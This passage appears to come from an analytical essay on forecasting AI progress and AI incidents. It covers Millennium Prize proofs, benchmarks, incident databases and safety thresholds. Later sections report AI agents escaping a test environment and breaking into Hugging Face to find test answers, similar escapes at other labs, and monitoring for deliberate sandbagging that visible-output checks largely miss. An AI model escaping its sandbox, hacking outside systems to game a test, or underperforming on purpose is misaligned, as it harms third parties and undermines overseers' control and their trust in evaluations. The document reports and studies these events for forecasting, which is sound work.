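The interviewer then suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years, a hazard of 4% a year. That is almost the same as the panel's hazard until 2030, although the panel was forecasting only solutions that depended on AI. Mayland objected that the problems were much older than the prize. If each of the seven problems had been open for about 100 years, people had solved one in 700 problem-years, and the combined hazard for the remaining six would be 6/700, or about 0.9% a year.

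Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, far above what either base rate implies. Hassabis' statement influenced Mayland most, and Mayland had to judge whether the head of an AI company was exaggerating. Mayland also expected very powerful AI by 2040, and thought that underestimating AI progress was more likely than overestimating it. The median superforecaster on the panel gave 20.5% for 2030, and Mayland suggested that the others might have given less weight to Hassabis' statement or more to the prize rules.

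Mayland's forecasts imply a hazard of 0.009 per year until the end of 2027, 0.16 from 2028 to 2030 and 0.11 in the 2030s. The hazard jumps in 2028 because of the prize rules, not because Mayland expected a sudden improvement in AI. If Clay always accepted a solution exactly two years after publication, the same forecasts would give a 2% chance of a published solution by the end of 2025, about 12% by early September 2026 and 40% by the end of 2028.

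### The proofs and the prize rules

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smoothly moving fluid governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can develop, in finite time, a singularity, a point at which the equations break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, using a model that was not available to the public.

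*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that it started work on September 1, after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI set its model to work on all six open problems. The agents had a Navier–Stokes solution on September 5, after about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The result therefore surprised people with access to the model, though it was only days away when the work began.

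A second problem was solved on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*), and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. They had been working on related problems with AI for almost a year before OpenAI began.

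None of this resolves the LEAP question yet. In September the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process was deliberately unhurried. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reports that the institute will not validate OpenAI's solution for at least two years. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, the institute calls the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects that understanding it will take arduous effort.

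Even if the two years began on the day OpenAI published its proof, they would not end until September 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve no. The 2030 question can resolve yes only if a qualifying outlet publishes a solution by the end of 2028 and mathematicians accept it in time. If the institute takes seven years again, its decision will come in 2033 at the earliest.

A forecast that looks bad judged by the date of the proof can thus look good judged by the date of resolution. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a panel member's review of forecasts, describes Todd's own forecast of 7% by December 2027 as "woefully off". If the question resolves no, that forecast will receive a Brier score of 0.07², or about 0.005, which is close to perfect. Scoring forecasts against the date of the proof would better measure how well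 the panel foresaw AI's abilities.

### How surprising the first proof was

The first proof appeared just under 13 months after the survey opened. At the panel's hazard of 0.045 per year, the chance of a solution within 13 months was 1 − exp(−0.045 × 13/12), or 4.8%. Using the average hazard until 2030 instead gives 4.4%.

These figures assume that the experts were forecasting a proof. If they had applied the two-year rule, their 20% by 2030 would be the chance of a published solution by the end of 2028, and the chance within 13 months would rise to 7%. But most of them cannot have applied the rule strictly, because their 10% by 2027 would then mean a 10% chance of a published solution in the last four months of 2025 and only a slightly larger chance over the next three years.

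One such event cannot show that a panel is badly calibrated, and this case attracts attention because the event came so early. The strength of the evidence depends on which hazard rate is compared with the panel's. A hazard of 0.5 per year would have given a 42% chance within 13 months, about nine times the panel's figure. Someone who had given that rate a 10% probability and the panel's rate 90% should now consider the two about equally likely.

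The same calculation can compare the experts' forecasts. A constant hazard that reaches 50% by 2030 gives a 13% chance within 13 months, while one that reaches 10% gives 2.1%. The proof was therefore at least six times as likely under the highest quarter of forecasts as under the lowest, unless the more optimistic experts expected most of the hazard to come later.

The Riemann proof adds less evidence against the panel's forecast than it seems to, because both solutions came after large improvements in AI models and are closer to one surprise than to two independent ones. At the panel's rate, the chance of at least two solutions within 15 months would be about 0.15%, but only if solutions came independently.

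Other forecasters had expected a longer wait. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about a harder milestone, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. Before the proof, 17 forecasters gave this milestone a 26.5% chance of occurring by the start of 2030, and their median date was December 2035.

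In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an important open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem. The median answer was about 2054, which corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.024 per year and a 4% chance by September 2026. Less than a year later, forecasts from LEAP's experts implied a median roughly 17 years earlier. The difference may reflect AI progress between the surveys, different respondents or LEAP's broader wording, which also counts substantial assistance from AI.

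### Benchmarks and time horizons

LEAP's benchmark forecasts were wrong in a similar way. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. According to Todd, AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. It therefore passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 more than four years early. Todd had expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026.

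The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In a survey that ended on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025.

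A score of 33% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test set had only 15 problems. A reader commenting on the institute's post noted that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four previous leaders had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. If five models each had an independent 20% chance of solving each problem, there would be a 59% chance that at least one solved five or more. The forecast for 2030 was still much too low if Todd's 53% is right, but it was hard to tell from the first reports how much the models' abilities had improved.

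The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon from a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast six hours and in October considered that forecast on track.

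### The 2022 tournament

LEAP's questions date from a period of rapid progress, but forecasters made errors earlier too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The AI questions among them were about three benchmarks (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for reading long texts) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems earned in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

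| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models improve all four results at once, so the four outcomes are not independent. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen using the superforecasters' numbers, and 1 in 500 using the experts'. With the strongest possible positive dependence, the joint chance would equal the smallest single probability, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The four results are therefore much weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests, although both groups gave too little probability to fast progress.

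The same people expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had a median forecast of 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general tendency to underestimate technological change cannot explain errors in both directions.

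### AI milestones that came late

AI forecasts can also be too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) grades well-known public predictions. As of September 4, it had settled five, and only one was correct, a forecast of Olympiad gold by 2025. The four incorrect forecasts were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025.

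Three of the four late milestones involve the use of AI in workplaces, which depends on employers as well as on what a model can do. Mayland makes a similar argument about self-driving cars, saying that AI's capabilities grow faster than people put them to use. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected driverless vehicles to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while Mayland forecast 2.2%, expecting regulators and manufacturing to slow their spread.

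But some economic results exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it reached $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

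### How each scorecard selects its events

The early-resolution bias that Lehmann measured on Metaculus could make the forecasts on each of these scorecards look less accurate than they were. In October 2026, Todd could already count a 2030 FrontierMath forecast as too low if the best score had passed it, since the best score cannot fall, but a forecast above that score still had four years to come true. The problem is much smaller for Todd's comparisons with forecasts for the end of 2026, which had about ten weeks left, and it does not affect those for the end of 2025.

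In the 2022 tournament, the Olympiad question was about the year AI would first win gold, so it could resolve in 2025 only because AI won that year. Without that question, the average probabilities rise to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. Selecting early events therefore does not explain the low probabilities.

The researcher survey is a weaker case, because Todd singles out one milestone that AI reached decades before the median date. The survey's other milestones would show whether the researchers' predicted dates were usually too late. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics, but one correct prediction is weak evidence when many public figures make predictions.

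AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite bias, because it selects the "loudest public predictions", and bold claims about imminent change attract the most attention. Todd found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic overall. Anyone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Scoring all the forecasts on a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes would avoid both kinds of selection.

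### Where the forecasts went wrong

A milestone forecast can fail because it gets the trend wrong, misjudges the level of ability the milestone requires, or adds up probability over time incorrectly. LEAP's data support the first two explanations better than the third.

The time-horizon forecasts were mainly wrong about the trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April 20 and the end of 2026 would be 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every 7.1 months, which is the pace METR found in its original study. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time of METR's 50% horizon during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. If the 80% horizon had kept doubling at that rate, it would have reached 7.9 hours by the end of 2026.

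Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one. Later that year, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of full automation of AI research before 2028, partly because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Redwood Research then revised its expectations toward faster progress after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed better than expected.

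Simple extrapolation would have avoided some of these errors. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that continued the current trend or one that predicted no change. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend-continuing algorithm. Both algorithms benefited from the many questions about unlikely events or slowly changing quantities, so the result does not show that extrapolation is best when a trend is accelerating.

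Some forecasters had the general trend right but misjudged the score it implied. Todd had not appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer. On FrontierMath, the rise from 40% to 94% multiplied the odds by 23.5. Multiplying the odds by the same factor would raise a score of 2% to only 32%, so a score that rises slowly at first can be nearly perfect soon afterward.

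The step from benchmarks to famous open problems was harder to judge. Many LEAP experts with low forecasts argued that olympiad problems have known solution techniques, whereas a Millennium problem requires new concepts. Todd expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding new ideas. The proofs show that this gap was smaller than these forecasters thought, but a forecaster could not have estimated its size from benchmark scores alone.

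The scale of the attempt also mattered. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $10 million on computing and electricity. To predict the month of the proof, a forecaster would have had to predict when a company would spend that much on an attempt. OpenAI spent that much partly because of a rumor about its competitors.

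There is little sign that the experts failed to account for the length of the window. Unlike the ordinary forecasters in the Syria experiment, they gave much higher probabilities for longer windows. If the hazard implied by their 10% for 2027 had stayed constant, the chance would have been 21% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, and they answered 20% and 60%. Better arithmetic would not have raised the panel's hazard to the 0.64 per year needed for a 50% chance of a proof within 13 months, which is 14 times the panel's rate.

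The panel might still have made the same mistake as people in the marble bets, by thinking about one problem and underestimating the chance that AI would solve at least one of the six. If six independent problems each had a 4% chance of being solved in a year, the chance of at least one solution that year would be 22%. LEAP's published results do not include separate probabilities for the six problems, so they cannot be used to check whether the panel made this mistake. Researchers could test for it by asking one group to forecast each problem separately and another to forecast whether AI will solve any of them.

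### How the panel has updated

The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 repeated a question from the previous summer on how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with 7 for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The survey ended four months before the Navier–Stokes proof, so these answers do not reflect it.

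The updated forecasts still implied a marked slowdown. The experts' median forecasts for the 80% time horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2030. That growth is 1.23 doublings, which implies a doubling time of 29 to 39 months after 2026, compared with about seven months in the same experts' forecast for 2026. As with the Millennium question, the two medians may come from different people. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, which implies a doubling time of 10 to 20 months.

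The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. LEAP defines AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The overall probability by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. On the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, or 60% overall. Assuming a constant hazard between those dates, the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057.

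Two later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question on when a major government will first restrict the release of an AI model, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits, such as longer lives.

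## Records of AI incidents and warning signs

Forecasts of AI incidents are harder to check than benchmark forecasts, which can be compared with published scores, because incident records miss many events and add others late. The two main public collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The AIID accepts submissions from anyone and relies mostly on news reports, while the OECD monitor finds incidents by searching the news directly.

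### What the databases record

The AIID includes any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions with those in recent laws, which are narrower. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also requires actual harm. California's SB 53 covers deaths and injuries from loss of control of an advanced model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. A near miss could therefore be the first event of its kind in the AIID but not count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act.

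The two collections also differ greatly in size. The OECD monitor recorded more than 500 incidents and hazards a month by late 2023, according to *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025). The AIID had 1,200 incidents in total in October 2025, based on 5,300 reports.

The count in either collection can rise for several reasons. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the risk per use, the amount of use, and the chance that someone notices and reports an incident. Suppose the number of AI systems doubles, each becomes 20% less likely to cause an incident, and the share of incidents that reach the news rises from 10% to 15%. The recorded count then rises by a factor of 2 × 0.8 × 1.5, or 2.4, although every system has become safer.

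Counts of recent incidents tend to be too low because many incidents are reported late. For incidents involving self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between the event and the report. The log-normal curve they fitted has a median of only 17 days but a long tail. Under this curve, about 59% of incidents appear within 30 days, so if the database lists six incidents from a day 30 days ago, the best estimate of the true number is about ten.

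The same curve affects questions that are resolved using the database. If an incident happens during a year, and is equally likely to happen at any time in it, there is a 77% chance that the database will include it by the end of that year. An incident with a 10% chance of happening that year would therefore have about an 8% chance of being recorded before the deadline.

### A test against mandatory reports

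Abraham and colleagues borrow methods from epidemiologists, who face similar problems when they track a disease through incomplete case reports. Abraham and colleagues correct the incident counts for delay, divide them by a measure of exposure where one exists, and adjust for press attention, which they measure with Google searches. They then assign each month to one of six phases, ranging from no known occurrence through rapid expansion to rare and under control.

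Self-driving cars offer an unusual chance to test this approach because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID over 85 months. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. Shifting one series by two months to allow for press delay raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

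The phases agreed in 13 of the 85 months, or 15.3%. Two unrelated series with the same mix of phases would have agreed 9.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a comparison achieves:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The AIID listed no incidents in 46 of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month. This is the most worrying result for a first-occurrence forecast, because an empty month in the database is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

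The two sources disagree partly because they record different kinds of events. The AIID cases included allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software and a navigation app that had directed drivers toward wildfires. Neither would appear in California's collision reports. A minor collision must be reported to the state but may never make the news. The low kappa therefore shows that the AIID is a poor substitute for California's records, but not that it would be equally poor at capturing incidents serious enough to make the news.

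Press attention can raise an incident count while actual incidents are falling. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in state records fell almost to zero, but the incident level in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose over the same period because of the publicity.

Correcting for exposure also changed the trend, though less clearly. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of AIID incidents was roughly flat, while the number per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to growing use rather than growing danger. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the rate may have been constant.

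They did better by reading the reports themselves. From the AIID alone, they could identify Cruise's expansion in 2022 and withdrawal in 2023, two important changes in how much self-driving cars were used in California. But they already knew the industry's history, so this did not test whether experts could spot such changes as they happened.

For most kinds of AI incident, nobody publishes a measure of exposure comparable to miles driven. In a second case study, on deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of users who had bookmarked popular deepfake tools on the software site GitHub. With this correction, the estimated risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the surge in raw counts. But bookmarks are a poor measure of how often people make deepfakes, so the date is uncertain.

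### Forecasts of incident counts

Forecasters have nonetheless used both collections to project future counts. One method is Poisson regression, which assumes that incidents happen independently and that the expected number grows by a constant percentage each year. A model of this kind, fitted to the AIID's yearly totals and allowing faster growth from 2021, projected 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030, which over five years is growth of 43% to 62% a year. In tests on 2022 to 2024, the model did not always beat using the recent average as the forecast, but it did much better in 2024, when counts surged.

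The assumption of independence is reasonable for some incidents. Abraham and colleagues counted the self-driving incidents by the date they happened and found an average of 0.62 a month. A Poisson process with this average would have no incidents in 54% of months, and the actual share was 57%. But when the counts used the date of the report, their variance was at least 12 times their average, because one event can prompt many reports. A forecaster who treats reports as independent events will be far too confident about the total.

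The OECD monitor's monthly count of AI incidents rose from about 20 in 2018 to more than 500 in late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. Cebrian and colleagues used data up to October 2024 to draw three scenarios for 2030 with exponential smoothing, which extends a series while giving more weight to recent values. Incidents exceed 2,500 a month in the worst case and reach about 1,000 in the average case. In the best case, strict regulation brings them below current levels.

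The count had grown by roughly 80% a year until late 2023. Even the worst case implies that growth then slows to about 30% a year. The scenarios have no probabilities and together cover almost any outcome, so by 2030 we will be able to tell which one came closest, but not whether the forecast was well calibrated.

### From counts to the first severe incident

The date of the first severe incident depends on both the number of incidents and the share that are severe, so even a perfect forecast of the number would not be enough to predict it. Suppose that incidents above some level of damage happen 0.2 times a year, and that the chance of such an incident doing at least k times that much damage is k^(−a). This is a power law with tail exponent a, the heavy-tailed case of the generalized Pareto distribution. Incidents that do at least ten times that much damage then happen 0.2 × 10^(−a) times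 a year.

| Tail exponent | Yearly rate of incidents ten times larger | Chance within five years | Chance if all incidents become six times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 9.5% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.0063 | 3.1% | 17% |

The last column applies only if severe incidents become more frequent along with minor ones. If the growth comes from an increase in minor deepfakes, or from journalists paying more attention, the chance of a severe incident does not change.

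The exponent a is hard to estimate. Its standard error is about a/√n, where n is the number of incidents above the threshold, so it takes roughly 25 incidents to tell an exponent of 1 from one of 1.5. At 0.2 incidents a year, collecting that many would take 125 years. The forecaster therefore has to lower the threshold to include smaller incidents, and assume that the pattern among them continues to much larger ones.

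Existing severity labels are of limited help. Of the 75 self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, the database rated 33 as negligible, 39 as minor, three as substantial and none as severe, even though the data included fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018. The ratings came from a field about national-security impact, which apparently does not measure physical harm, so a tail fitted to them would not help estimate deaths.

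Terrorism has a much longer record of casualties than AI. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 to estimate how likely an attack as deadly as September 11 had been. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people, so the deadliest attack left in the data had killed about 500. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a tail distribution to each, and averaged the resulting probabilities.

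| Tail model | Chance per deadly attack | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 1 in 111,000 | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 1 in 64,000 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law | 1 in 37,000 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, start of tail also estimated | 1 in 29,000 | 35% | 18–67% |

The power law had a tail exponent of about 1.4, and statistical tests did not show which model fitted best. Clauset and Woodard therefore give a range of 11% to 35% and conclude that the attack was not a statistical outlier.

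The range probably understates the uncertainty. An analysis of only international attacks, about 12% of the data, gave an estimate of 48%. The chance for all attacks cannot be lower than the chance for some of them, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) reports that other statisticians also questioned the modeling of the tail and the assumption that attacks are independent and follow one unchanging distribution.

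For the decade from 2012 to 2021, the forecast depended even more on the number of attacks than on the choice of tail model. The chance of another attack on that scale was 4% to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000. A decade without such an attack would be weak evidence about which tail model is right, because in the middle scenario it is only 1.5 times as likely under the log-normal model as under the power law.

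Forecasting AI incidents would be harder on both counts. The number of AI systems is changing quickly, and more capable systems may cause kinds of damage that earlier ones could not, which would change the tail of the severity distribution.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing its models' hacking ability internally, with some safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and the head of Hugging Face called it "possibly the first of its kind".

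There had been earlier signs that something like this could happen. METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies disclosed anonymously. If none of these 26 had reached another organization's systems, Laplace's rule would give a 1 in 28 chance that the next incident would, and a 49% chance that at least one of the next 26 would. The rule's initial estimates tend to be too high, as explained earlier, but the calculation shows that a forecaster could have based an estimate on related incidents even without an exact precedent.

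The list was incomplete. METR relied mostly on public reports and could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or not disclosed. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that a week after Hugging Face reported its breach, the security company Xbow disclosed a case from about seven months earlier. Xbow had forgotten to switch on the safeguards during a lab test, and its agent had broken into a system and stolen credentials. The Hugging Face intrusion may therefore have been only the first such event to become public.

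Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents going online without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. With this information, a forecaster at OpenAI should have given a much higher probability of a breach than one outside the company.

Whether a question about such an event resolved yes would have depended on its wording.

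| What the question requires | Does the intrusion count? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into another organization's systems | Yes |
| An AI agent does so although nobody told it to hack | Disputable, since the test called for hacking, but not of Hugging Face |
| A developer confirms by July 20 that its model did so | No, since OpenAI confirmed it on July 21 |
| An AI agent does so while working for a customer | No, since it happened in an internal test |
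| Loss of control of an AI model causes death or injury | No, since the damage was to computer systems |

The third row depends on a difference of a few days. Hugging Face had reported an AI-driven breach on July 16, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* notes, but did not yet know whose models were responsible.

A question about whether an AI would "go rogue" would have been even harder to resolve. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, uses that term, but Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) says the models were trying to complete their assigned tests "rather than going completely rogue". The reports agree about what the models did, so further investigation would not settle whether they went rogue.

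Similar disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) mentions a case at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The disclosures may have clustered even if the incidents did not, because a famous incident leads companies to search old logs and makes it easier to admit to a problem. Disclosures from four companies in such a short time therefore do not necessarily mean that the hazard suddenly rose.

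Counting the events is also difficult. OpenAI found that its agents had also used accounts on four other online services during the intrusion. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether repeated failures of one system count as one incident or many. The answer doesn't affect whether an event has happened at least once, but it could change the rate a forecaster uses to predict the next one by a factor of five.

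### Warning signs and silence

A warning sign has to occur, and someone has to notice and report it, so a forecast needs a probability for each stage. The forecasting question *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging* covers February 13, 2026 to the end of 2027. It resolves yes only if a leading Western AI company or a recognized auditor confirms that a model deliberately underperformed without being instructed to.

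Suppose that a forecaster in February 2026 thought there was a 60% chance that this would happen at least once in the window. The forecaster also thought that if it happened, there was a 40% chance that someone would detect it, and if they detected it, a 50% chance that they would confirm in time that it was deliberate. The probability of a yes is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 12%. The forecaster has to estimate each probability assuming that the earlier stages succeeded. For example, a developer who has just caught a model hiding its abilities may be much more willing to publish than past disclosures suggest.

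The same numbers show how little can be learned from silence. If the window closed without a confirmed case, the probability that the behavior had nonetheless occurred would be

0.6 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.12) = 55%.

The forecaster's probability would have fallen from 60% to 55%. If incidents were detected and disclosed 95% of the time, the absence of a report would lower it to 7% instead.

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no unprompted sandbagging. With perfect detection, this would rule out a rate above about 1 in 900 transcripts at 95% confidence. If the search caught only a fifth of cases, the limit would be about 1 in 180, assuming each case had an independent chance of being caught. In the institute's experiments, detection methods that relied only on a model's visible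 output were largely ineffective. More skillful sandbagging might therefore escape every time, in which case no number of clean transcripts would rule it out.

Automated monitoring misses ordinary failures as well. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Reporting laws don't solve this problem, because a company can report only the incidents it has noticed. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

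### Thresholds for automated AI research

Developers have also defined some warning signs in advance, as capability thresholds in their safety policies. When a model crosses a threshold, the policy requires stronger precautions. One threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording three companies were using in July 2026.

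| Developer | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, plausibly due in large part to automation |
| OpenAI | A model that produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Use of a model makes progress accelerate substantially from historical rates |

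Only the first two have numbers, and neither specifies exactly how to measure progress. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum of progress at five times the trend for at least three months. They argue that this matches Anthropic's threshold if progress has to stay doubled for a year. Five times the trend for a quarter of a year adds 4 × 0.25, or one extra year of normal progress, and so does twice the trend for a full year. But the two are different events for a forecaster, because progress that doubles and stays there would meet Anthropic's threshold without ever reaching five times the trend.

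They tested their proposal on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, using the company's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days after Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025. The index was therefore rising by 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year. To reach five times the trend, Mythos would have needed a score of about 175.

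A ratio of 2.66 is above two but well below five. Whether it met Anthropic's threshold depends on how long the faster pace has to last and how much of it AI caused. METR's later estimate for the company was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of two falls inside that interval, so a forecaster has to predict how the company will interpret its own rule as well as how fast AI will improve.

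The proposed test would also detect a crossing late. It needs at least three months of data and two published scores, and it measures the progress that led to a model, not the progress that the model later causes. A company could delay the test further by delaying a release.

In October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its thresholds for automated AI research by the end of 2027, which is a hazard of about 0.026 a month. Google DeepMind reported in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon that the model had not reached those thresholds. This is stronger evidence than the absence of a report, because the company had checked and published the result. The forecast is for a report, so the probability of a crossing should be higher. If Google DeepMind had an 80% chance of detecting a crossing and reporting it in time,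 a 31% chance of a report would imply a 39% chance of a crossing.

FutureSearch also gave a 43% chance that OpenAI had already met another milestone. OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern", but the question required a system that could work autonomously, and it was unclear whether this one qualified. A month without news would be a reason to lower the probability of a future event, but not to lower this 43%, because the uncertainty is about what "autonomously" means.
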